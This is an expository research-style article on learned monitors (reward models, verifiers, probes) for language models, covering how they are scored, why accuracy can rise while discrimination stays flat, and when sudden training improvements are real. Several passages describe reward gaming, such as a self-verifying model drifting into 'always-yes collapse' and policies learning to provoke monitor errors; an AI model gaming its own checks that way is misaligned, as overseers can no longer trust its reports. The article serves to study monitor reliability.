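# When a learned monitor becomes trustworthy during training

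## What learned monitors are and how their judgments are scored

A learned monitor is a trained model that scores or classifies the output of another model, called the policy. Learned monitors include reward models, verifiers and classifiers. Developers may also train the policy on the monitor's judgments.

Some outputs need no learned monitor because a short program can grade them. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of adding up the primes below 20. The program extracts the final number, compares it with 77 and returns a reward of 1 if they match. An explanation of opportunity cost has no answer key, so someone has to train a model to grade it. Mathematics needs learned monitors too, because answer keys exist only for problems that someone has already solved.

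A system from OpenAI serves as a running example. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a language model, the policy, to solve grade-school math problems and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They marked each solution by whether its final answer was right, then trained a second model, the monitor, to predict the marks. On a new problem, the policy wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the monitor scored highest. This improved performance roughly as much as making the policy 30 times larger.

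### Three kinds of monitor and their training

A reward model learns from preferences. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses, one chosen and one rejected; in the running example these could be a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. The model gives each response a number r. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the difference between the two numbers into a probability:

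P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

With scores of 2 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Swapping the scores raises the loss to 2.13. Because the formula uses only the difference between the scores, adding the same constant to every score changes neither the probability nor the loss, as Lambert points out. A reward of 5 therefore doesn't by itself show whether a response is correct. Getting a yes-or-no verdict from a reward model requires using labelled examples to find a cut-off.

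A verifier learns from single solutions marked correct or incorrect. A plain verifier outputs a probability p that the solution is correct, and its loss, the binary cross-entropy, is −log p for a correct solution and −log(1 − p) for an incorrect one. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) instead trained a language model to answer "Yes" or "No" and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. Such a verifier can write out its checking before it answers, and the paper averaged the score over 32 written checks. In one test problem, two streaming services cost $10 each, with a 20% discount for the pair. The solution being judged gave the total as $8, but the correct total was $16. The plain verifier scored this solution 0.999, while the one that wrote out its checking found the error and scored it 0.0015. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*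 (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train written verdicts, rewarding the model whenever its verdict matches the correctness label.

Verifiers also differ in how much of a solution each label covers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 individual steps, then trained a monitor to predict whether each step was right. A solution's score is the product of its step probabilities, so ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.60. When the monitor picked among 100 solutions to each of a set of recent exam questions, the step-level version chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a version trained on whole-answer labels. The two training sets differed in size and composition, so the step labels may not explain the whole difference. However, step labels also did better in a smaller experiment with matched data.

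Whole-answer labels count a solution as correct even when bad reasoning happens to reach the right number, a defect that Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for verifiers, includes a flawed derivation that ends in the right answer, written "4pi". A rule-based checker rejected the response because it did not recognise the spelling of π, while a verifier that looked only at the outcome accepted it. Whether that acceptance was a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted the label to judge the answer or the argument.

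The last kind of monitor, the classifier, sorts outputs into categories using their text or the activations of the model that produced or read them. Activations are the internal numbers a language model computes as it processes text. A small classifier trained on them is called a probe. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability, and is usually trained with the same cross-entropy loss as a verifier. Probes are appealing because they need little extra computation, since the monitored model has already computed the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used them in mathematics to predict whether a model's answer was right from its activations at the point where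 its reasoning reached that answer. A linear probe was sufficient for many of the models tested.

### Error rates and summary scores

Suppose a monitor judges 100 solutions from a policy that finds the problems hard. Only 20 of the solutions are correct.

| | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Incorrect solutions | 24 | 56 | 80 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions that the monitor accepts, 16/20 = 0.80. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect solutions that it accepts, 24/80 = 0.30. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, (16 + 56)/100 = 0.72.

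That accuracy looks respectable until one considers a monitor that rejects everything. It would score 0.80 without reading a single solution. Balanced accuracy closes the loophole by averaging the monitor's accuracy on the two groups, here (0.80 + 0.70)/2 = 0.75, and it gives the reject-everything monitor 0.50. Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, has the same content on another scale:

J = TPR − FPR = 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, and balanced accuracy = (J + 1)/2

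J is 1 for a perfect monitor, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones. It does not depend on how many of the solutions are correct. If the policy improved until 90% of solutions were correct and the monitor's two error rates stayed the same, accuracy would rise from 0.72 to 0.79 while J remained at 0.50. This makes J the natural measure of discriminative ability, meaning how well a monitor separates correct from incorrect outputs regardless of how common each is.

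*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason to prefer J when a monitor is used to compare models. If a policy is right a fraction x of the time, the monitor will accept a fraction TPR·x + FPR·(1 − x) of its outputs. The monitor in the table accepts 40% of outputs from a policy that is right 20% of the time, and 50% from one that is right 40% of the time. The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 10 because the monitor multiplies it by J, which is 0.5 here.

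In one case, two monitors checked 1,000 responses, 83 of which violated a rule. The first monitor had the higher J, 0.61 to 0.49, but the second was more accurate, 0.90 to 0.85, and raised fewer false alarms, 69 to 133. J gives equal weight to the rate of missed violations and the rate of false alarms, which not every user will want.

Most monitors output a score, and their error rates depend on where the user sets the cut-off. AUC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR at every cut-off, doesn't depend on that choice. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half, which is the definition used in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026). If two correct solutions score 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four possible pairs are in the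 right order and the AUC is 0.75. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average. A monitor with a high AUC would work well at some cut-off, but it can still make many errors at the one in use.

A high AUC also doesn't show what the monitor is responding to. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that predicted the correctness of answers to hard mathematics problems with an AUC of 0.81 on two models. A simple classifier given eleven surface features of the text, such as the number and length of sentences and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. Most of the probe's apparent ability to recognize correct answers could therefore have come from a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label without being what the label means.

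### Which errors matter for which use

Developers use monitors to train a policy, to choose among a policy's outputs, and to raise alarms. An error rate that is acceptable for one use can be far too high for another.

In training, the monitor's verdicts become rewards. A common method compares each response with the average of a group of responses to the same prompt, so any reward that right and wrong answers receive equally often cancels out, and the remaining signal is proportional to J. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows in a simplified mathematical model that the policy improves if J is above 0, drifts at 0 and gets worse below it. Experiments in the same paper, on programming tasks with artificially corrupted rewards, found the same boundary. By this account, a policy could still learn from the monitor in the table, which is wrong in 28 of 100 verdicts, but more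 slowly. This tolerance applies to random errors. Errors that a policy can learn to provoke are far more damaging, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies.

Choosing among samples is less forgiving of false positives. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out the chance of submitting a correct answer when a system draws N samples and picks at random among those the monitor accepts:

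success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a is the probability that a sample is both correct and accepted, and s is the probability that it is accepted. For a problem the policy solves 20% of the time, the table's error rates give a = 0.16 and s = 0.40. With ten samples, the probability that at least one is correct is 0.89, but the probability that the system submits a correct one is just under 0.40. More sampling cannot raise this probability above 0.40. The limit is a/s, the monitor's precision, which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. With no false positives, the limit would be 1 however many correct solutions the monitor missed, and the misses would only mean that the system needed more samples.

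Systems that submit the top-scoring sample need the monitor to rank samples correctly within a single problem. A monitor can get a good AUC across many problems partly by giving high scores to every attempt at the easy ones, which does not help in choosing between two attempts at a hard one. On a set of software-engineering tasks, Iyengar measured an AUC of 0.79 with all tasks pooled and 0.75 within tasks. The maths system of Cobbe and colleagues improved with up to 400 candidates per problem but began to get worse beyond that, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the monitor scores highly.

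When a monitor looks for something rare, most of its alarms can be false even if its error rates are low. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) revisits a calculation about software that searches the web for text in a rare language. The software finds 9,900 of the 10,000 documents that exist, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Over 100 billion documents, that rate yields 10 million false hits, so only about one hit in a thousand is real, even though the classifier's J is almost 0.99. The same arithmetic applies to a monitor looking for rare misuse, although this classifier does not judge a model's output. Kramár and colleagues accordingly gave the most weight to false alarms on harmless traffic when they set their probes' cut-offs. They also tested a two-stage system in which the probe decides clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a large language model. The large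 model handled fewer than 10% of requests, and the two together still missed fewer attacks than the large model did alone.

### Checkpoints, held-out data and distribution shift

All of these scores describe one checkpoint, a saved copy of the monitor at one point in its training, and other checkpoints may behave differently. Cobbe and colleagues compared a monitor that scored only finished solutions with one that produced a score after every token, a word-sized unit of text. The token-level monitor learned more slowly at first, so an early comparison would have favored the other design, but it ended up the better of the two. It was still improving late in training, when the other monitor had begun to overfit, meaning that it fit its training examples at the expense of new ones.

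The scores also need to come from held-out data, examples that played no part in training. A maths monitor that has seen other solutions to a test problem may simply remember the answer, so Subhnil and colleagues kept all the solutions to any one problem on the same side of the split between training and test data. Lightman and colleagues took some of their test questions from exams released after the underlying model's pre-training data was compiled. If developers tune a cut-off on the test examples, the error rates on those examples will make the monitor look more accurate than it is.

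Scores on a held-out set, even a clean one, are evidence only about outputs like those in the set. Distribution shift occurs when the outputs a monitor judges in use differ systematically from those in its training data. Its effects were uneven in Zhang and colleagues' tests of correctness probes. A probe trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, had an AUC of 0.76 on the harder AIME exam, only 0.04 below a probe trained on AIME itself. But its predicted probabilities were off by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.10 for the AIME probe, so a cut-off chosen on MATH could well fail on AIME even though the ranking stayed nearly as accurate. A probe trained on grade-school problems and tested on logic puzzles had an AUC of 0.56, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance.

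An improving policy causes distribution shift because its mistakes change. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier without an answer key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. The same unchanged verifier therefore had a false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepted) of 0.32 on the weak model and 0.83 on the strong one.

A developer training a monitor has several checkpoints and a set of scores for each. Any of these scores may reflect the mix of correct and incorrect outputs, a shortcut, or a test set that resembles the training data too closely. When in training, and on what evidence, can anyone rely on the monitor's judgments?

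## A rising verification score without any ability to tell right from wrong

A verifier that answers "correct" to everything is right whenever the policy's solution is right, so its accuracy equals the policy's success rate. If training raises that success rate from 30% to 70%, the verifier's accuracy also rises from 0.30 to 0.70. The verifier still accepts every incorrect solution, even though its rising accuracy looks like learning on a plot. Its true-positive and false-positive rates are both 1 throughout, so Youden's J stays at 0.

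Verifiers that only lean towards "correct" get part of the same lift. When a policy solves a share x of problems,

accuracy = TPR·x + (1 − FPR)·(1 − x)

so if the error rates stay fixed while x rises by Δx, accuracy changes by (TPR + FPR − 1)·Δx. A verifier with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.80 has a J of only 0.15, yet its accuracy goes from 0.43 to 0.73 as the policy goes from 30% to 70%. A strict verifier suffers the opposite effect. One that always answers "incorrect" starts at 0.70 and ends at 0.30.

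Some real verifiers are about this lenient. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters search for errors in their own solutions to competition problems from OlympiadBench. The smaller model flagged 12.5% of its wrong solutions and the larger flagged 8.8%. About 45% of the solutions they passed were wrong. The solutions they flagged were nearly always wrong, so the models had some ability to tell right from wrong. The reported rates imply a J of roughly 0.12 for the smaller model and 0.09 for the larger.

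### Two phases in FABSVer

*FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding accurate verdicts during training eventually removes this leniency, but that the verification score starts rising well before then.

Earlier methods had a model write a solution and then judge it in response to a second prompt. An example is the system that Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, called RISE. FABSVer puts everything in one response: the reasoning, the answer, and a written check that ends in "Correct" or "Incorrect". This cut training time to between 51% and 71% of what RISE needed. A program compares the answer with the answer key and gives one of four rewards:

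| | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Answer incorrect | 0.25 | 0 |

A badly formatted response also gets 0. Pan and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 base models, with 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters, on the harder MATH problems. They plotted the rewards for answers and verdicts separately.

Early in training, the verdict reward and answer reward curves were nearly identical at all three sizes, because the models called almost all of their own answers correct. The verdict reward rose only because the answers were getting better, which Pan and colleagues call free-riding. Once the answers were improving more slowly, the verdict reward rose a second time and overtook the answer reward. In this phase, which they call forced learning, a model could gain much more reward only by recognising its own errors, because answer quality was levelling off.

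These curves are unusually direct evidence because they come from a monitor during its own training. The free-riding phase is well supported, since constant approval would produce matching curves. The explanation of the later phase is less secure. Recognising a wrong answer earns an extra 0.25 throughout training, and wrong answers are most common at the start, so the plateau creates no new incentive. Perhaps gains from better answers dominate the early updates.

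The reward scheme also favours leniency. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is p for saying "Correct" and 0.25 + 0.25p for saying "Incorrect". "Correct" therefore has the higher expected reward whenever p is above one third. So a model that solves over a third of its training problems, but cannot tell which ones, does best by approving everything. The warm-up may have added to the bias in the two smaller models. Because they had trouble with the response format, Pan and colleagues first fine-tuned them on 5,000 correct responses from the 7B model's training run, for which the accurate verdict is always "Correct". But the 7B model went through the same early phase without this warm-up.

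Pan and colleagues also found that the final gap between verdict and answer rewards was smaller in larger models, and suggest that these models already had more verification ability from pretraining. A simpler possible explanation is that stronger policies leave less room for a gap, since even a perfect verifier can beat the policy's success rate only by the share of answers that are wrong.

### The final scores against constant verdicts

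Across five mathematics benchmarks, the 1.5B model trained with FABSVer averaged 79.8% on verification and 26.6% on reasoning. The same base model trained only to solve problems averaged 26.8% on verification and 24.0% on reasoning. Pan and colleagues, who took the second pair of figures from Liu and colleagues, conclude that training for reasoning alone doesn't produce good self-verification.

The reasoning-only models seem to approve nearly every solution. Their average verification accuracy rises with size, from 26.8% to 35.8% to 46.6%, but this need not reflect growing skill, because the share of problems they solve rises almost in step, from 24.0% to 32.5% to 41.7%. On the AIME exam, the 1.5B model solved 2.1% of problems and correctly judged 5.0% of its solutions, so it recognised at most about one in twenty of its wrong answers.

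Pan and colleagues measured the jump to 79.8% by plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that agreed with the answer key over eight responses per problem. They gave no true-positive or false-positive rates. Since the FABSVer model gets 73.4% of problems wrong on average, a model that always output "Incorrect" would score 73.4%. Most of the apparent gain could therefore come from switching from one constant verdict to the other.

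The individual benchmarks are more informative. For each one, the best constant verdict scores the larger of the share of problems solved and the share missed. The accuracy and the success rate together also limit J. On MATH, for instance, the model must have rejected at least 56% of the wrong solutions to reach its reported accuracy, even if it accepted every correct one. The last column below gives the full range of J for the 1.5B model.

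| Benchmark | Problems solved | Best constant verdict | FABSVer's verdicts | Possible J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 56.8% | 56.8% | 81.0% | 0.56 to 0.67 |
| AMC | 30.6% | 69.4% | 83.1% | 0.45 to 0.76 |
| OlympiadBench | 22.4% | 77.6% | 81.9% | 0.19 to 0.77 |
| AIME | 4.6% | 95.4% | 91.7% | −0.04 to 0.91 |
| Minerva | 18.7% | 81.3% | 61.4% | −0.24 to 0.53 |

The results on MATH and AMC show substantial discrimination between right and wrong answers, and those on OlympiadBench show at least some. The AIME score of 91.7% is the highest in the table but the least informative, since the model would have scored higher by rejecting everything. On Minerva, it would have scored 20 points higher that way. These two scores are not evidence that the model could tell right from wrong on those benchmarks, but they don't prove that it couldn't, because a verifier with a positive J can still score lower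 than a constant verdict when one class is rare.

The two larger models also beat the best constant verdict on MATH, AMC and OlympiadBench and fall short of it on AIME and Minerva. Pan and colleagues write that larger models achieve higher verification scores, but the averages they report fall as model size increases, from 79.8% to 77.0% to 73.7%. The average for the best constant verdict falls faster, from 76.1% to 73.1% to 68.1%, so the models' margin over it grows from just under four points to nearly six. Pan and colleagues may therefore be right that larger models verify better, although their averages don't show it.

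As with an AUC pooled across problems, a model can also beat a constant verdict just by recognising which problems are too hard for it. The comparison with reasoning-only training isn't quite like for like, because Liu and colleagues collected verdicts with a separate prompt and required an exact match on a three-way score, with a category for missing answers. This is a harder test than a choice between two words.

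A cleaner comparison keeps the judged solutions fixed, so that changes in the policy's own solutions cannot affect the score. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* did this with solutions written by a different model. Training a 1.5B model only to solve problems barely changed its verification accuracy, from 45.6% to 46.0%, while training it to verify raised accuracy to 62.3%. Results for larger models were mixed. Solving-only training lowered the 3B model's accuracy by 4.6 points but raised the 7B model's by 4.4, almost as much as verification training did. The paper doesn't report what share of the test solutions were correct, so readers can't compare these scores with the accuracy of always giving the same verdict.

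### How training can push a verifier into a constant verdict

A verifier can also drift towards a constant verdict during training. In *Critique to Verify* (2025), Yang, Guo and colleagues trained verifiers by reinforcement learning on data in which most solutions were wrong, and found the models tended to label everything "False". They fixed this by sampling correct and incorrect solutions in equal numbers, so a verifier that always gives the same verdict is right only half the time. *Learning to Self-Verify* balanced every training batch in the same way, because a policy's own solutions are mostly wrong early in training and mostly right later.

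Balancing depends on having labels. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the verdict is the reward. The task was to follow instructions, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". A language model turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and the reward for a response depended on how many items the verifier marked "yes". In the self-verifying version, a single model wrote the responses and marked them.

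In FABSVer, the answer key limited free-riding because approval earned reward only when the answer was correct. In the setup Dash and colleagues describe, approval was always rewarded, and they call the result always-yes collapse. In a run without safeguards, the model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following that a program can grade, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400 while the measured reward improved. They base their claim of collapse on this divergence and did not publish the verifier's error rates over the run.

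They give two causes. First, the writer and verifier share biases, so the verifier is likely to be most overconfident about the responses the model produces most easily. Second, writing and verifying use the same parameters, so an update can raise the reward either by improving the responses or by making the verdicts more permissive, and the training objective rewards both equally.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that the shared parameters caused most of the damage. When Dash and colleagues used a separate, frozen copy of the initial model as the verifier, IFEval was 73.8% after 200 steps, about where it started. Training with this poor verifier didn't improve the policy, but it didn't make it worse either. The runs differed in length, so the comparison is only suggestive.

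To fix this, the model marks each checklist item several times, which reduces noise in the reward. It also trains as a verifier on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses where its votes favored one answer clearly enough. Finally, when a response fails the checklist overall, a penalty lowers the rate of "yes" votes on items that still received at least one.

With known labels, three votes per item and a strong penalty, IFEval reached 74.8%. It rose to 75.6% with a weaker penalty, 76.3% with recent responses added, and 77.0% with eight votes. These runs lasted only 100 steps, compared with 400 for the collapse, so it is unclear whether the remedy holds up over longer training. The gain was also modest. The same starting model reached 82.4% in 200 steps with a separate, stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-20B.

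The remedy still relies on labels from outside the model. This is consistent with the survey by Gupta and Joshi, who conclude that a small amount of external verification recovers most of what models lose when they train on rewards they generate themselves.

### Which scores expose a constant verdict

The table again shows the verifier that always answers "correct". F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the true-positive rate). Macro-F1 averages the F1 for correct solutions with the F1 for incorrect ones.

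| Score | Policy solves 30% | Policy solves 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Precision | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy, precision and both kinds of F1 rise even though the verifier never changes, and recall looks perfect. Only the last three rows reveal the problem. Reporting the true-positive and false-positive rates side by side also reveals it, and shows whether the verifier accepts everything (both rates near 1) or rejects everything (both near 0).

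The choice of score matters even among verifiers that don't give every answer the same verdict. Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices among three judges of varying quality. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking models 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

A verifier's accuracy can rise while it gets worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models as verifiers on sets with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions where possible. As the models writing the solutions got stronger, the verifiers caught substantially fewer wrong answers and accepted only slightly more right ones. Suppose a verifier always accepts 90% of correct solutions, but its rejection rate for wrong ones drops from 68% to 17%, as in Gupta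 and Joshi's example. If the policy's success rate rises from 30% to 90% over the same period, the verifier's accuracy rises from 0.75 to 0.83 while J falls from 0.58 to 0.07.

Scores like AUC and J can mislead in the other direction when a monitor checks only one of several requirements. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, examined a monitor that checked whether answers to grade-school maths problems were in the required format, and scored it against full success, which also required the right answer. During training, the share of the policy's failures that were in the right format rose from 16% to 96%. The monitor's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, even though it still separated badly formatted answers from successful ones almost perfectly. A flawless format checker would have dropped almost as far, because its AUC is 1 − q/2, where q is the share of failures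 with good formatting. An AUC near 0.5 on a policy's latest outputs can therefore mean that the monitor ignores correctness, or that the policy has stopped making the mistakes the monitor was built to catch. Testing the monitor on a stored set that still contains those mistakes distinguishes these cases.

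## When a sudden improvement is real and when it comes from the measurement

Testing every checkpoint on the same stored outputs keeps changes in the policy from moving a monitor's scores. The resulting curve can still stay flat and then shoot up while the monitor improves at a constant rate. A transition is a rise in discriminative ability that is steep compared with the training before and after it. A steep stretch of a curve is good evidence of one only if it meets four conditions:

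1. The rise shows in a continuous score, such as AUC or the mean margin (the average score of correct outputs minus the average score of incorrect ones), and not only in yes-or-no verdicts.
2. It is larger than sampling error and steeper than the earlier trend.
3. It recurs when the developer repeats the training with other random seeds, the numbers that fix the initial weights and the order of the data.
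4. No change in the mix of test items, the cut-off or the learning-rate schedule (the plan for how large the training updates are at each step) explains it.

Small test sets produce jumps by chance. The monitor in the earlier example, which judged 20 correct and 80 incorrect solutions, had a J of 0.50, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/20 + 0.3 × 0.7/80), or about 0.10. Two checkpoints tested on separate samples of that size would have to differ by about 0.29 to meet the usual 95% standard. Testing both on the same solutions usually helps, because hard items lower both scores. But searching a curve for its steepest part makes it more likely that the jump found is due to chance. Among 40 gaps between neighbouring checkpoints, a 95% test would flag about two even if the monitor had stopped improving.

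To compare a rise with the earlier trend, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, looked for the point where a curve bends upwards most sharply:

break(f, Δ) = the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Suppose a monitor's AUC is 0.61, 0.62 and 0.75 at three evenly spaced checkpoints. The gain between checkpoints rises from 0.01 to 0.13, so the bend at the middle checkpoint is 0.12. If each AUC has an independent standard error of 0.02, the bend has a standard error of √6 × 0.02, or about 0.05, so a bend of 0.12 is unlikely to be noise. The formula picks out a point even when the data are a straight line plus noise, so it can locate a transition but can't show that one happened. It also can't resolve changes shorter than the gap between checkpoints. With checkpoints 10,000 steps apart, a rise that took 500 steps can look the same as one that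 took 9,000.

A jump in a single run may also be due to chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the final layers of a small language model and retrained it with 80 different seeds on the same mix of data, a tenth of it multiple-choice questions. Some runs stayed near 0% on these questions, while others reached 25% or more. Since some runs may never make the jump, it is worth reporting the share that do.

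The learning-rate schedule is on the list because changing the size of the updates can change when an improvement arrives, or whether it arrives at all. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, trained small models on arithmetic problems where test accuracy normally jumps after about 5,000 steps. Raising the learning rate fivefold just before the jump made it happen almost 700 steps earlier on average. Cutting the rate to a tenth prevented the jump in two of three runs. An ability that appears after a schedule change may be real, but its timing is then weak evidence about the monitor. Repeating the run with the change at a different step would show whether the timing of the improvement shifts with it.

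### How a cut-off turns steady progress into a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many sudden gains in language models come from the choice of metric. They compared models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints of a single model. If an answer has L tokens and each is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 raises the success rate from 0.03 to 0.17, 0.59 and 0.95.

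"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" scored the same GPT-3 outputs in different ways. The models seemed to acquire four-digit addition suddenly under exact match, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. When the score was the number of wrong tokens, improvement was smooth. On larger test sets, even the small models, which had looked incapable of the task, scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the reported sudden abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple choice.

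Accept-or-reject verdicts have the same effect. Suppose half of the solutions are correct, and a verifier accepts any solution that scores above 0. Correct solutions score 4 on average throughout training, while the average for incorrect ones falls by 1 every 1,000 steps. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Step | Mean score of incorrect solutions | Mean margin | AUC | Accuracy | Youden's J |
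|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | −1 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The margin grows by the same amount from each measurement to the next. Accuracy barely changes up to step 3,000, then nearly doubles by step 5,000 as the scores of incorrect solutions cross the cut-off. At step 1,000 the verifier could already rank 92% of pairs correctly (an AUC of 0.92), and a cut-off of 3.5 would have given it an accuracy of 0.84. J jumps at the same time as accuracy because it depends on the same cut-off. FABSVer's verdict reward is also based on yes-or-no verdicts, so its later rise could partly come from scores crossing a cut-off.

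*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general rule that when a benchmark reports the probability that a continuous score Z exceeds a threshold τ, that probability can change sharply even when the distribution of Z changes smoothly.

Continuous scores can also mislead. AUC counts each pair as right or wrong, so it can climb quickly if many nearly tied pairs switch to the correct order at about the same time. The mean margin avoids this, but doubling every score doubles the margin without changing the order of any pair. Dividing the margin by the spread of the scores removes that problem. A rise in both AUC and the rescaled margin is more convincing than a rise in either alone.

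An early claim about models' ability to judge answers is open to the same objection. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, asked models to decide whether solutions to maths, coding and question-answering tasks were correct. Only the large models did noticeably better than guessing, and Luo and colleagues called the ability emergent. But they scored final verdicts, and smaller models could have had some ability that this scoring missed. They also compared models of different sizes, so their results don't show how the ability develops during training.

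Some jumps remain when the score changes. In Zhao and colleagues' 80 retraining runs, the successful and failed runs still formed two separate clusters when measured by loss. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes experiments in which models learned facts from invented biographies mixed into web text. Their performance jumped at a certain model size and at a certain share of biographies, and both jumps also appeared in the validation loss. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, conclude that the choice of score explains some of the reported cases but not all. Each curve therefore needs to be checked individually.

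Averages can also hide a sudden improvement. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may learn many separate skills abruptly while its total loss falls smoothly, because the jumps come at different times. A verifier might learn to catch arithmetic slips at step 2,000 and missing cases at step 6,000, yet its overall AUC could appear to rise steadily. Plotting each type of error separately would show both jumps.

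### Grokking and whether it happens outside toy tasks

In grokking, a model reaches near-perfect accuracy on its training examples early, stays poor on held-out examples for a long time, and then quickly becomes accurate on those too. In a typical experiment, a small transformer learns to multiply two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 97. The training set contains 30% of the possible pairs. In eight such runs by Golwala, accuracy on the remaining pairs passed 95% between steps 4,200 and 5,900.

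Inside the network, the change is more gradual. Barez and colleagues describe analyses of similar models that found a circuit for computing the answer with trigonometric identities. The circuit grew throughout the plateau, while the model still relied on memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped once the circuit was complete and the model had lost the memorised answers. One explanation is that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours whichever solution gets the same result with smaller weights. This account correctly predicted that a model could also lose its ability to generalise under some conditions.

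Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, doubt that grokking matters for practical models. It appears mostly on small algorithmic datasets and becomes less extreme as the dataset grows. Researchers have produced it on other kinds of data, but by starting from greatly inflated weights. When they wrote, attempts to observe it in realistic settings had failed. The curve also often looks striking partly because it plots accuracy, and plots of the loss look less remarkable.

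*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* argues against the sceptics, citing an experiment that produced grokking on real-world questions whose answers require combining several facts. The experimenters had to add to the underlying set of facts to produce grokking, so the result shows that it can happen on such data, not that it happens in ordinary training. Golwala's results fit the sceptics' point about dataset size. The model passed 95% after 15,800 steps when trained on a fifth of the pairs and after 3,100 steps when trained on half, although each figure comes from a single run.

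These experiments did not involve reward models or verifiers. A developer whose verifier has memorised its training solutions and does poorly on new ones therefore has little reason to expect longer training to fix the problem. Barez and colleagues also caution that nobody has shown that the numerical findings on grokking hold in large-scale pretraining.

### A transition in how a language model handles grammar

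Chen and colleagues documented a transition in BERT, an older type of language model, which they trained to fill in hidden words in ordinary text. They examined its attention heads, the components that let it draw on other words in the text. When BERT fills in "nests", one head might draw on "ugly", which describes the nests, and another on "builds", the verb that takes "nests" as its object.

During a brief window early in training, attention heads began to specialise in grammatical links between words. The researchers measured this by reading each sentence's grammatical structure off the attention pattern and comparing it with the correct analysis. The accuracy of these readings spiked and then levelled off while the model's loss kept falling steeply. The model then improved sharply at preferring grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. The whole drop in the loss took 20,000 to 30,000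 steps and recurred in all three seeds. Both improvements also showed in continuous scores.

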